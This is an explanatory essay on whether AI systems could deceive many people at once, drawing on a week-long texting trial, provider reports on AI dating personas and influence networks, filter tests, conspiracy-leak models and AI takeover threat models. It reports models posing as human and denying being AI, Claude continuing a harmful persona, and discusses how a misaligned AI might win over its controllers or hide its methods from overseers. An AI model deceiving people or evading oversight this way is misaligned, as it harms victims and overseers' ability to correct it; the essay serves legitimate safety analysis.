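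The claim about the blazer was false, but it doesn't seem to have been part of any plan. A deceiver has to avoid accidental falsehoods like this as well as maintain its deliberate lies, because a pointless invention can attract as much attention as a useful one. The cubes illustrate a different weakness. A target may upset the plan just by continuing to ask for things, even without seeing through the story. An agent too eager to please might promise the official the whole building when the investor expects to fill it with stock.

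Those results came from Claude 3.7 Sonnet. By December 2025, The Decoder reports, the project was making a profit with Claude Sonnet 4 and 4.5, better tools and new sites in New York and London. Anthropic changed several things at once, so it's unclear how much the newer models contributed to the profit. Customers could still manipulate the agents, which also made legal errors and tended to be too friendly without strict guidelines. Even these models are now at least about a year old, and METR's horizons have lengthened a great deal over the past year.

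Andon Labs, the company behind Vending-Bench, has run similar businesses elsewhere. Its *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) describes seven real vending machines in the offices of AI and related companies. Agents chose the stock, prices and suppliers, and customers could send them requests on Slack, a workplace messaging service. People helped with physical tasks such as restocking. By 2026 the company had agents in real cafes, shops and radio stations. In a talk also called *Vending-Bench*, the company's co-founder Petersson (2026) explains how the records of these businesses can be turned into repeatable tests. Such tests would allow a fair comparison between models, although a recorded customer can't react to an answer the original agent never gave.

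These projects come closest to testing agents among many real people over weeks, but their published results mostly cover money and memorable incidents. To judge whether an agent could handle the manager's three targets, researchers would need to count the promises it made to each customer and how many it forgot, broke or confused with someone else's.

A shopkeeper also gets feedback that a deceiver does not. A customer whose order never arrives will usually complain, and the agent can then apologise and send another. An official who begins to doubt the training centre has good reason to hide his doubts while he makes a few calls to check, so the agent may hear least from him when it most needs to change its plan.

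## What have AI systems done with real people?

Customers of an AI-run shop usually know they are dealing with an AI. Gressel and colleagues, alongside their interviews with scam insiders, ran a trial in which participants did not know. For a week, 22 people texted two partners, one human and one AI, and believed both were human. On the last day, each partner asked the participant to install a harmless app. About 46% did so for the AI and 18% for the human, and participants also reported trusting the AI more.

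### A week of texting

The researchers recruited volunteers mainly through a university and described the trial as a study of how people form relationships online. Participants had to chat with each partner on WhatsApp, by text only, for at least 15 minutes a day. The chats were friendly, not romantic. Both partners followed a seven-day plan based on scammers' playbooks, which moved from small talk to more personal subjects and finally to the request.

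Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote the AI's messages. Each morning, software gave it a new prompt containing the persona's life story, the plan for the day, a summary of each earlier day and the last 20 messages. The software added new messages to the prompt as they arrived. On the seventh day, the model could therefore read a detail from the second day only if it was in the second day's summary or someone had mentioned it again recently. Other software timed the replies and controlled whether the AI restarted a conversation that had gone quiet.

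This memory sometimes failed. The AI forgot a participant's name and introduced itself to someone it already knew, but people accepted its apologies for being forgetful. These lapses would have counted as errors on a memory test, but they did little harm in a friendly chat because people forget things too.

At the end of the week, participants rated both partners in questionnaires. The AI scored higher on overall trust (p = 0.007). If people trusted the two equally, a gap at least this large would appear in only about 7 of every 1,000 trials. The AI's lead was clearest on emotional trust, such as feeling able to confide in the partner (p = 0.004), and less certain on trust that the partner would keep promises (p = 0.076).

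The evidence about the app is weaker. With 22 participants, 46% and 18% are about ten people and four people. Since everyone had both partners, the strength of the result depends on how many people installed both apps. If all four who agreed to the human's request also agreed to the AI's, a standard test gives p = 0.03. If none of them did, it gives p = 0.18, and the gap could easily be due to chance.

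The AI also had a better pretext, which may explain some of its success. The human partners recommended a puzzle app, while the AI recommended a productivity app that its persona had mentioned two days earlier, claiming to be helping a friend improve it. That early mention was a small piece of long-range preparation, like mentioning in February that a training centre might open late, but the researchers had planned it.

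Participants sent 70% to 80% of their messages to the AI, and several praised it as a good listener. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training, who took part as one of their regular duties. Unlike scam workers, they didn't have months of practice or face the threat of punishment for missing a quota. The AI therefore did better than lightly trained amateurs in this trial, but a gang's experienced scam workers might do better than the AI.

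### Why the doubts came to nothing

Some participants briefly suspected that their partner was an AI, usually because it seemed to know so much, but nearly all of them decided it was human. One asked the male persona whether he was using AI to write his answers. The persona said he was typing between work projects, and the participant believed him.

After the trial, the researchers told the 22 participants that one of their two partners had been an AI and asked which one. Twenty chose correctly, compared with the 11 or so expected from guessing. The researchers attributed this to hindsight bias, since people who know the answer tend to reinterpret earlier oddities as obvious signs, but that doesn't explain why so many chose the right partner. Participants must have noticed real differences between the partners during the week, and learning that one was an AI was enough for them to make sense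 of those differences. The people in Eckhaus and colleagues' Mafia games, who knew from the start that one player was an AI, also identified it much more often than chance. An agent that passes as human with unsuspecting people may therefore fail with people who have just been warned.

The sample was small and mostly well educated. Of the 32 people who started the main study, 10 withdrew, which the researchers attributed to lack of time or interest. If people who found the chats dull or odd were more likely to leave, the results overstate how well both partners did. The daily minimum also kept people talking who might otherwise have stopped replying. An app costs much less than an investment, and the trial lasted only a week, whereas real romance-baiting scams can take months.

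The trial's most important limit as evidence about deceiving several people at once is that participants had no contact with one another. The researchers asked them not to discuss the study with anyone until it was over. The AI had only two personas, a software engineer from Mumbai for the women and a social media consultant from Delhi for the men, so 14 women got to know versions of the same man. If two of them had met, they might have found that his childhood differed in places, because the model could invent details in each chat. The trial doesn't show whether the AI could have explained the differences.

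### Dating apps with thousands of personas

Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) describes a much larger deception outside the laboratory, which it calls GTG-15001. A Chinese app studio built more than 20 dating apps, advertised them as fully human and used Claude to play most of the people on them. Over two weeks in April 2026, Anthropic found more than 4,700 AI personas in the operation. They had talked to at least 25,000 people, and Claude had handled about 2.36 million messages.

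That makes at most about 94 messages per person, or seven a day. At 25 tokens each, they would fill less than 2,400 tokens, so an average user's history would have fitted easily into a context window. Dividing the number of people by the number of personas gives about five people per persona. Many users probably chatted with several personas, so each relationship would have been even shorter, averaging about 24 messages if each user had talked to four.

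These are averages, and some users must have left after a few messages while others wrote hundreds. Some relationships may also have begun before the two weeks or continued after them. The figures are evidence of scale, but they don't show that the personas could keep up a complicated deception for months.

The stories also did not depend on one another. Every user heard the same basic claim, that a real person was interested in them, and each conversation followed a fixed sequence of stages. If two friends discovered they were chatting with the same woman, they would have learned only that she was chatting with two men, which is normal on a dating app. The studio made its money by selling users more messages, so it could profit from a conversation within days and did not need to steer anyone towards one large payment weeks later.

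The model did only part of the work. Separate software recorded which users had begun to suspect that they were talking to a bot. This was a very simple picture of each user, covering only the belief the studio most needed to know about. The software also invented likes and profile visitors. The studio paid real people to handle live video calls and follow users on social media, and mixed their profiles with the AI ones, at about one human profile for every three AI profiles. A smaller model suggested replies for these workers to send.

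None of the insiders Gressel and colleagues interviewed in 2024 and 2025 reported a model running the whole trust-building stage. The dating personas did run by themselves, at least in a cheap fraud where losing one user hardly mattered. Anthropic described a related case from 2025, in which someone offered other scammers a Telegram bot that wrote dating messages for them.

The figures include everyone who took part in a conversation, whether they were fooled for two weeks or guessed the truth after three messages. The studio evidently expected some people to become suspicious, since it built software to track suspicion.

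### Scams that people still run

Other frauds have combined AI with human staff. OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (2026) describes a case the company named "Date Bait", in which a fake dating agency advertised to young men in Indonesia. A chatbot posing as a receptionist greeted the men who clicked on the adverts. Human operators using ChatGPT and automated replies continued the conversation on Telegram, until a "mentor" took over and pressed the target to make increasingly large payments.

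The gang, probably in Cambodia, also had ChatGPT write daily reports on its targets. These listed each man's name and status, the staff dealing with him and the amount the gang hoped to take at the end. MI5's files served a similar purpose, though the gang's reports held far less about each relationship. The scammers' messages suggest they were dealing with hundreds of targets at a time and making thousands of dollars a day, but OpenAI couldn't confirm either.

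A second Cambodian network ran romance, investment, gambling and fake police scams together. OpenAI's *Disrupting a Criminal Scam Operation* (2026) estimates from the scammers' communications that this network, too, may have dealt with hundreds of targets. The network told some of them to keep the conversations secret.

Another group in OpenAI's February report invented at least six law firms that offered to recover money for people who had already lost it to fraud. It gave its targets bogus confidentiality agreements to discourage them from seeking outside help, so the scammers seem to have worried more about friends, banks and real lawyers than about other victims. They were careless about consistency and sometimes used the same invented lawyer at several firms, which a cautious victim could have noticed by looking up two of them.

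### Opposite stories for different audiences

These scammers didn't need to tell their targets incompatible stories, but a network of about 70 false news sites told different audiences opposite ones. Anthropic traced the network, GTG-54002, to LKM Company, a digital advertising agency in France. The network published at least 8,913 articles in about 20 languages. It used Claude to write new articles and rewrite real ones, sometimes slanting the same story in opposite political directions for different readers. Its politics seemed to depend on who was paying. Each site had a matching account on X, and more than 250 other false accounts commented on the articles.

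Like the manager with the warehouse, the agency told incompatible stories, but its task was much easier. Newspapers often disagree, so a reader who found both versions of a story would have had little reason to suspect that one company had written both. The agency also didn't have to answer readers' questions or remember what any reader believed. And most readers of a site aimed at Brazil would never see one aimed at the Democratic Republic of Congo.

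The similarity of its articles exposed the network. On 11 September 2025, its sites published almost identical articles about the conflict between Congo and Rwanda within three minutes of each other, which independent newsrooms don't do. Masterman had warned MI5 against the same mistake. The false news sites also shared a host, which helped investigators connect them to one Claude account. The operation is evidence that AI can produce opposing stories in bulk, but most of the articles attracted few real readers, so it isn't evidence that many people believed them.

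An earlier network did reply to people. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering malicious uses of Claude* (2025) describes a business that sold political influence to clients in several countries through more than 100 false personas on X and Facebook. Claude kept each persona's politics consistent across the two sites and decided whether it should like, share, answer or ignore a post. The personas engaged with tens of thousands of real accounts, though none of their posts went viral. Because the personas wrote in public, the operator had to keep about 100 characters consistent but didn't need a separate history for each reader.

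### Targets who know each other

A few of the known cases involved people who were more likely to talk to each other about what they'd been told. In one, GTG-84006, operators had an AI agent read about 8,400 Telegram posts by a real Iranian activist, imitate his style and hold live conversations with his contacts. Anthropic linked the operation to the MEK, an exiled Iranian opposition group, and believes the contacts didn't know an AI was involved. The operators also analysed almost 52,000 messages from these conversations to build profiles of dozens of people in Iran.

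The contacts all knew the activist, and some of them presumably knew each other. If two of them compared messages, their accounts would mostly agree, because they had all heard the same cover story, that they were talking to him, and the operators sent the same invented news headline to more than 30 of them at once. The greater danger was that a contact would reach the real activist another way. It is not known how often this happened, because the company cannot directly observe an influence operation once it goes live and has to rely on outside evidence.

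Another operator could read some of what possible targets were saying to one another. In GTG-14010, which Anthropic connects to the Chinese government, Claude turned messages from more than 100 monitored WhatsApp groups into records, including profiles of people who might be open to recruitment. The operator, who knew no Arabic, then used Claude to write to people in Syria in the regional dialect, hoping to get information about Uyghur armed units. A deceiver who can read a group chat has a weaker version of the advantage MI5 gained from intercepted messages. If two targets discover a contradiction, the deceiver may see this in time to prepare an answer.

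In the clearest recent case of deceiving people who work together, the operators relied mainly on people rather than AI. CNA's *Russian fake think-tank with real employees exposed in 'most complex' influence operation* reports that Russian operators set up a false research centre for Latin America and hired local staff, who interviewed experts and wrote reports, apparently without knowing whom they were working for. Like most of Biopreparat's workers, the staff shared a cover story that fitted their daily work. KJZZ's *OpenAI caught Russians and Iranians using ChatGPT for influence campaigns* (2026) reports that the operators used ChatGPT mostly to tell their superiors how well the work was going.

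### Why filters missed the romance scams

AI companies use *content filters*, programs that flag messages that look harmful. Gressel and colleagues tested three of them on conversations written by GPT-4.1. They used 250 romance-baiting conversations, each covering seven days of first contact and trust-building, and the same number of tax scams, online shopping scams and ordinary chats. Three experts on these scams reviewed 40% of the romance-baiting conversations for realism. The filters examined one message at a time, and a conversation counted as flagged if any of its messages was flagged. The table shows the percentage of conversations each filter flagged.

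| Type of conversation | Llama Guard 3 (Meta) | Moderation API (OpenAI) | Perspective (Google) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tax scam | 97.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Online shopping scam | 75.6 | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Romance baiting | 2.0 | 18.8 | 1.6 |
| Ordinary chat | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.0 |

Every flag in the romance-baiting conversations was a false alarm, so the 18.8% includes no scams caught for the right reason. In one conversation, the filter flagged an affectionate joke about someone's awkwardness as harassment.

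OpenAI's and Google's filters mainly check for abusive language, so they also missed the scams that Llama Guard caught. Llama Guard did well on tax scams because their messages contain threats and demands. A scammer building trust asks about the target's day and sympathises with his problems, as a friend would. These messages are harmful only because of what the scammer plans to do later, which a filter can't detect by reading them one at a time.

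The test was hard because the conversations ended before anyone asked for an investment. But in real gangs, senior staff usually handle that stage, and they may use a different model or none, so the company behind the first model might see only the friendly part. Filters that follow a whole conversation could do better. Gressel and colleagues recommend checking for patterns such as rapid intimacy followed by talk of money.

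The model holding the conversation is not a reliable safeguard either. The dating studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary companion app, and no single exchange revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in effectively every exchange Anthropic sampled. In a few cases, Claude recognised in its reasoning that the deception might harm someone, including users who had mentioned serious illness or distress, but it still answered as the persona. In a separate test, Gressel and colleagues instructed three models to pose as human, then asked them in five different ways whether they were AI. In 300 attempts, none of the models said they were.

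### What a provider can compare

A target sees only their own conversation, but the company providing the model may see thousands. A single persona that claims to be human could be part of a harmless role-playing game, but thousands of them, run by the same studio and talking to 25,000 people, are much harder to explain that way. The provider can compare conversations, as the officers in Berlin could compare the reports of any two agents. Unlike those officers, its staff have no reputation to lose if the personas turn out to be false.

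Anthropic used methods that group and summarise large numbers of conversations to find patterns across them, along with classifiers that check individual requests and answers. It says this combination helped it detect and investigate the network of political personas. A provider can look for contradictions and also for sameness, such as 70 newsrooms with one account. The training centre, the furniture storage and the large order would all have been in the manager's account if she had used one AI service to write to all three of her targets.

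Deceivers also leave evidence when they use a model to organise their work. The daily reports in "Date Bait" listed the victims and how much the gang hoped to take from each. The Russian operators described their research centre in their reports, and Darren Linvill, who studies online influence operations at Clemson University, told KJZZ that this attempt to save themselves work had helped get them caught. Someone deceiving hundreds of people can hardly manage without records, and those records can expose the deception.

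But comparison works only if the provider can connect the conversations. *Magnet* (2026), a study of other kinds of misuse, points out that many detection systems assume a harmful request will appear within a single conversation. It proposes tracking what a user assembles over several conversations, but its method connects them by account and assumes that the attacker uses only one. Real operators often use several. The person behind a false news operation in Bangladesh used 29 Claude accounts in turn, according to Anthropic. The dating studio used models from different companies for different jobs, so no single company had records of the whole operation.

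Companies can fill some of the gaps by sharing what they find. OpenAI began investigating the second Cambodian network after a lead from WhatsApp, and a tip from OpenAI led Anthropic to a network of false political posts in Kenya. But no outside company can see the conversations of someone who runs a model on their own computers. According to OpenAI, a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to help plan a campaign against Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused, but the user's later reports suggest that the campaign went ahead without its help. The reports also describe locally run models being used in a wider programme of such operations.

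These cases are known because somebody caught them, and Anthropic says it chose its cases because they were notable and that they aren't typical of misuse. More careful operations, and those run on private models, are probably missing. The successes may also be exaggerated, because much of the evidence for them comes from the deceivers' own records. The Russian operators even asked ChatGPT to find events they hadn't caused but could take credit for.

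A deception of three acquaintances would also be much harder to find this way than one of 25,000 strangers. The manager might need only a few dozen messages, each resembling ordinary business correspondence, and she could send them from an account she also used for honest work. The lack of such cases in the companies' reports is therefore only weak evidence that nobody has tried one with AI.

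## Would a catastrophic plot demand more than mass fraud does?

The studio behind the AI dating apps expected some users to become suspicious and could do without them, but a plot to seize power might fail if it lost even one person. Suppose a deceiver has 100 targets, each with an independent 1% chance of seeing through the deception. On average, one of them will. A fraudster still has the other 99, so the loss is small. But if any one target can ruin the plan, it works only if all 100 stay fooled, which has a probability of 0.99¹⁰⁰, or about 37%.

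Many plans fall between these extremes. If a helper who sees the truth can leave and be replaced, the only danger is that they warn somebody. If one in ten of those helpers does, the risk per person falls to 0.1% and the plan has a 90% chance of surviving. Other plans, such as a petition that needs 90 signatures from 100 people, need to deceive only some of their targets. The table compares these cases, assuming that people who see through the petition just don't sign.

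| Chance that each target sees through it | Fraud: average number still fooled | Success if any 90 of 100 will do | Survival if one in ten who see through it raises the alarm | Survival if any one can ruin it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | over 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 5% | 95 | 99% | 61% | 0.6% |
| 10% | 90 | 58% | 37% | 1 in 38,000 |

How hard a deception is to carry out depends on how many people could ruin it, not on how much harm it would do. The companion to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* describes a hypothetical plot with only a couple of human assistants. If each of two assistants independently had a 10% chance of seeing through the plot, it would go undetected 81% of the time.

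Fraudsters can also try again. Three independent attempts, each with a 37% chance of success, have a 75% chance of succeeding at least once. But that assumes a failed attempt puts nobody on guard, and a failed attempt to seize power would probably start a search for whoever was behind it.

### How long do conspiracies last?

A common argument against conspiracy theories is that somebody would have talked. Grimes (2016), in *On the Viability of Conspiratorial Beliefs*, turned this into a formula to test claims such as the one that NASA faked the moon landings. Let N be the number of people who know the secret and p the chance that any one of them gives it away in a year, by accident or on purpose. The chance that nobody does is (1−p)ᴺ, so the chance of at least one leak is 1 − (1−p)ᴺ. Grimes treats this as a yearly rate, which makes the probability of exposure within t years

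L = 1 − e^(−t(1 − (1−p)ᴺ)).

Grimes estimated p from three secrets that came out: the PRISM surveillance programme of America's National Security Agency (NSA); the Tuskegee experiment, in which US health officials withheld treatment from Black men with syphilis; and faulty forensic work at the FBI. He assumed that each secret had at least an even chance of coming out by the time it did. PRISM gave the lowest value, about 4 in a million per person per year, assuming that all 30,000 NSA staff knew about it for six years.

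At that rate, a secret that 1,000 people know has a 4% chance of coming out within ten years. If all 411,000 people who worked for NASA at its peak had known of a hoax, it would have had a 95% chance of coming out within 3.7 years. But the FBI case gave a p about 60 times higher, which raises the ten-year chance for 1,000 people to 89%.

The original paper also contained a mathematical error. When the number of conspirators shrank over time, the probability that the secret had already come out could fall, which is impossible. The handling editor said in PLOS ONE's *Reader Comments* (2016) that the conclusions should survive a new analysis. Martin Robbins, who criticised the paper in *The maths of the paper disproving conspiracy theories don't add up* (2017), replied that a method deserves suspicion if a major error makes no difference to its conclusion. Grimes's *Correction* (2016) fixed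 the formula and kept the conclusions, which assumed a constant number of conspirators.

The choice of data is a bigger problem. Hagen (2022), in *Do Conspiracies Tend to Fail?*, points out that all three secrets came out, so they are weak evidence about secrets that never do. Grimes also counted whole organisations, when a faked moon landing might have needed only a few hundred people who knew the truth. With 300 people, the lowest value of p gives a 6% chance of exposure in 50 years. The formula therefore adds little to the excellent evidence that the landings happened. Grimes (2021), in *Medical disinformation and the unviable nature of COVID-19 conspiracy theories*, again counted everyone, and estimated that a hoax by the 52,765 staff of 20 public health bodies would have an even chance of lasting 171 weeks.

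However, counting fewer people doesn't necessarily make conspiracies look more likely to stay secret. If only 300 of the NSA's staff had known about PRISM, the estimate of p would be a hundred times higher, and a secret known to 300 people would have only an even chance of lasting six years.

Hagen also disputes the assumption that one leak is enough to expose a conspiracy. A technician at the phone company AT&T described the NSA's access to its data in 2006, but little happened until Edward Snowden produced proof in 2013. The philosopher David Coady argues that many conspiracies need secrecy only until they have achieved their purpose, which matters most for a seizure of power. If 100 people knew of a plot for one year, its chance of exposure would be 0.04% with Grimes's lowest value of p and 2.4% with his highest. The model is weak evidence against small, quick plots, even though it makes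 huge plots that must stay secret permanently look hopeless.

### Helpers who know and helpers who don't

Grimes counts only people who know the secret, so if an AI kept all its human helpers ignorant, N would be zero and the formula would give no chance of exposure. The formula leaves out discovery by people outside the conspiracy, such as deceived helpers.

An accomplice can give the secret away at any moment but usually has reasons not to, such as money, loyalty or fear of prison. A deceived helper can't reveal the plot until he discovers it, but once he does, he has much less reason to keep quiet. The official who signed for a training centre could report the manager without confessing to anything. He also made things worse for her at the dinner by asking an innocent question, when an accomplice could have covered for her.

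Hagen quotes the philosopher Dentith's point that a conspiracy can look big even if only a few members know its full extent. Such a plot faces two risks: the insiders may reveal it, and the members they deceive may discover the truth. At Biopreparat, senior insiders revealed the programme, while most workers went on believing the cover story.

### Choosing people who are easy to deceive

A deceiver can save a lot of work by approaching only credulous people. In *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?*, Herley (2012) asked why email scammers kept using a story that had become a joke. In one online catalogue of scam emails, 51% mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned a different West African country.

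Herley argues that sending the emails costs almost nothing, but corresponding with everyone who replies takes a lot of work. A scammer loses money on people who write back for a while and then realise what is happening. An absurd first email deters most of these people from replying.

Suppose a believable email brings 1,000 replies, 20 of them from people who will eventually pay $600. An absurd one brings 50 replies, 10 of them from people who will pay that amount. If each correspondence costs $20 in labour, the believable email loses $8,000 and the absurd one makes $5,000. These figures are invented, and real ones are hard to find. Cognition and Culture's *Why do scammers persist in saying they are from Nigeria?* objects that Herley had no data on which emails succeed, and suggests that beginners may use the Nigerian story simply because it is cheap.

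Language models change this calculation. If a model cuts the cost of each correspondence to 20 cents, the believable email makes $11,800 and the absurd one $5,990, so it also pays to pursue people who are more sceptical. Schneier and Raghavan predicted this shift in *Brace Yourself for a Tidal Wave of ChatGPT Email Scams* (2023). In the Complex Systems podcast episode *LLMs and the economics of Evil, Inc., with Manish Goregaokar*, Goregaokar warned that people who felt too clever for the Nigerian scam should no longer feel safe.

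A plotter who approaches the wrong person wastes labour and also risks exposing the plot. Suppose 1 in 100 people with the right access would believe the story and help, and each of the others has a 1 in 1,000 chance of raising a serious alarm. Approaching people one by one until someone helps carries about a 9% risk of an alarm, and finding ten helpers carries about a 61% risk. Making each conversation cheaper doesn't reduce that risk. Choosing credulous people is enough for fraud and for many small favours, but it works for a seizure of power only if the plot needs just a few helpers and they are interchangeable.

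### Asking for less, leaving things out, or paying

People have less to believe when each is asked for something ordinary. A courier doesn't need a long story to deliver a parcel. A plotter could get a lot of minor help this way, and *The AI Criminal Mastermind* describes hypothetical crimes that hired people carry out in parts. But this would be enough to seize power only if every step that needed a person looked ordinary. Someone who is asked to hand over authority or use force will want to know why.

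A deceiver can also tell the truth selectively. The manager could have told all three people that the firm wanted a warehouse and left out the loan. Their accounts would then have matched, but the official would have had little reason to sign. Leaving things out works best when the facts the deceiver shares give people a reason to do what the deceiver wants. This could be enough to sell a bad investment, or to influence a government if officials relied on the deceiver to choose which facts they saw. But officials who pooled what they had heard might notice what was missing.

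Finally, a deceiver can pay people. Someone who does lawful work for a fair wage may need no cover story, so money can buy a lot of help. But if the work is criminal, the deceiver must either hide that from the worker with a cover story or risk the worker leaking it. Ordinary fraud has this problem too. Herley notes that criminals can steal bank passwords by the million, but to empty the accounts they have to recruit and manage "mules", who move the money. A seizure of power would presumably need more people with more to lose, and many of them would refuse at any price.

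### Could an AI win over the people who oversee it?

Carlsmith (2021), in *Is Power-Seeking AI an Existential Risk?*, argues that if AI agents much more intelligent than people had faulty objectives, they would plausibly have reasons to seek power over people, because power is useful for almost any goal. TakeOverBench's *AI takes over using persuasion and manipulation* describes one way this could happen, through social engineering and long-range planning. It claims that such takeovers become possible once AIs have certain dangerous capabilities. Their likelihood also depends on how many people the AI must fool and what one sceptic can do to stop it.

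A forum post from early 2026, *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive, especially absent mitigations*, describes an AI that has long given a politician excellent advice. The AI then claims that a trusted human adviser is secretly undermining the politician. A colleague's remark, a think-tank report and letters from voters all seem to confirm this, but the AI has influenced much of that evidence. The post assumes that the AI beats people at every job they can do remotely, that training can't easily make it honest, and that different AIs work together.

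This adviser would be in a better position than most plotters, because it could fail and try again. A politician who rejects a piece of slanted advice will probably take it for an ordinary mistake, and the post's author says the AI needs to succeed only occasionally. Forged evidence is riskier. If the politician discovered one fabricated report, investigators could re-examine everything the AI had told anyone in government, so one discovery could end the whole scheme. The AI would therefore do better to present true facts selectively, which the author expects to be enough in many cases.

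A commenter on *Powerful misaligned AIs may be extremely persuasive* compares such AIs to human technical advisers. Advisers often exaggerate threats in their own field, and politicians sometimes trust them too much, but the commenter notes that this has not been deadly to democracies. The author replies that human advisers can't reach so many decision-makers at once or control so much of what they read. The commenter accepts that officials would be tempted to defer to a very capable AI, but thinks "persuasion" is the wrong name for it. *Risks from AI persuasion* also leaves open whether persuasion is a separate threat or part of the general difficulty of making AI systems do what people intend. The label matters less than whether officials still check the advice, since human advisers have been tolerable partly because officials could ask someone else.

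### Moving people gradually, without one consistent story

*The Memetic Cocoon Threat Model*, another forum post, argues that an AI could build a mass movement without telling everyone the same story or being consistent, as long as it gradually moved people in its favour. Some supporters might revere the AI, while others might only want the prosperity it brought. If enough people supported the AI, shutting it down would become politically difficult.

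The author considers a simpler plan, in which the AI wins over the few company staff who control it, and rejects it as too risky. Unless the AI won over nearly all of them at about the same time, the company might split and outsiders might become alarmed. If the AI had a 90% chance of winning over each of ten staff, it would win over all ten only 35% of the time. By contrast, a movement of ten million people could lose a tenth of its members and still have nine million.

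Movements can also survive contradictions that would ruin a plot. Two supporters who discover that they were promised different things may each assume the other misunderstood. But a popular AI would still have to persuade people in authority to give it control, or take control by other means, and a few people might then be able to stop it. The author answers that each gain in support would loosen the restrictions on the AI a little. That would take a long time, and the author admits that the argument depends on there being one dominant AI and a long period in which AI can influence people but can't safely seize power. In late 2025, the author rated AI's planning and its influence at only 3 out of 10 each.

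### Swarms that don't need to stay hidden

*How malicious AI swarms can threaten democracy* (Schroeder, Cha and colleagues, 2026) describes a danger that depends more on memory and coordination. It defines a malicious swarm as a set of AI agents that have persistent identities and memories and coordinate towards shared goals while varying what they write. The agents also adapt to people's responses, need little human oversight and can work across several platforms. Together they could make a fringe opinion look like the view of many independent people.

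Such a swarm needs some of the manager's abilities, but contact between targets is much less of a threat to it. If two readers discuss what they saw, each may take the other's agreement as further evidence that the opinion is popular. Losing one reader matters little, and some attackers may even welcome exposure, because it makes people distrust everything they read. But if investigators connect the accounts, a platform could remove thousands of them at once.

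Schroeder and colleagues present the harms as possibilities that depend on how platforms and governments respond. They note that a human-run Russian operation on Twitter in 2016 had no detectable effect on opinions or turnout, and that 1% of users saw 70% of its content. They expect AI to overcome some of the limits on human-run operations. In their most extreme scenario, swarms spread so much doubt about courts and elections that the public accepts emergency rule. That would help someone seize power, but other people would still have to declare and enforce the emergency.

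### Institutions and the limits of persuasion

Narayanan and Kapoor make the best sceptical case in the Knight First Amendment Institute's *AI as Normal Technology* (2025). They predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained people at persuading others to act against their own interests. They observe that people in existing tests lose little or nothing by being persuaded. In one test, participants could lose at most a £20 bonus, which went to charity. The request in Gressel and colleagues' trial, which involved a harmless app, was also small, so that trial doesn't refute the prediction.

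*AI is not normal technology*, a 2026 reply, expects the prediction to prove wrong. A commenter on *Slightly-Super Persuasion Will Do* gives a reason to take the prediction seriously. Persuading others has long helped people reproduce, so evolution may have made humans very good at it, and AI will probably surpass them in mathematics and programming before it does in persuasion. The commenter is unsure, because language models already write persuasive arguments.

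Even if the prediction is right, it is little reassurance about fraud. Human scammers already persuade people to hand over their savings, and an AI that was only as persuasive could do the same in thousands of conversations at once. Also, not every deceived person knowingly acts against their own interests. The official, for example, thought that a training centre would be good for his city.

Narayanan and Kapoor's case about institutions is stronger. They recommend audits, monitoring and a rule from computer security called "least privilege", which gives each person or program only the access its job requires. Such measures can make deception much harder. If an AI has a 90% chance of getting any one official's approval, its chance of getting approval from three officials who judge independently is 73%, and any of the three can also report what looked wrong. But extra approvals help only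 if the officials have separate sources of information. If all three rely on summaries by the same AI, they may make the same mistake, and the chance could stay close to 90%.

### From people using AI to AI with its own goals

Nearly all the evidence from real deceptions concerns people who used AI but did much of the work themselves, as the dating studio's staff did. An AI deceiving for its own ends would have to find other ways to get that work done. Unlike MI5, which didn't have to worry that the Germans would read its files on their agents, the AI would also have to hide its methods from the company running it, which might be able to read its messages and notes.

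In other ways, fraud may understate what such an AI could do. Criminals can easily replace the victims they lose, so they have little need to deceive reliably. An AI that already worked for a government or a company would also start with advantages that no scammer has. People would know it was an AI and trust it for good reasons, and it could have access to their files. It would not need to invent a persona or a childhood, and could mislead people by choosing what to tell them.

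The real cases are therefore good evidence that AI can write convincing messages and build trust with many strangers. They are much weaker evidence that it could choose essential helpers, keep all of them fooled and do so under supervision. They also can't show whether an AI would want to, because Claude posed as a lonely stranger on the studio's instructions. Carlsmith gives reasons why an AI might seek power but doesn't document one doing so. The staged experiment in which models learned, without instructions, to manipulate vulnerable simulated users is more relevant, but those users couldn't call the company that ran the model.
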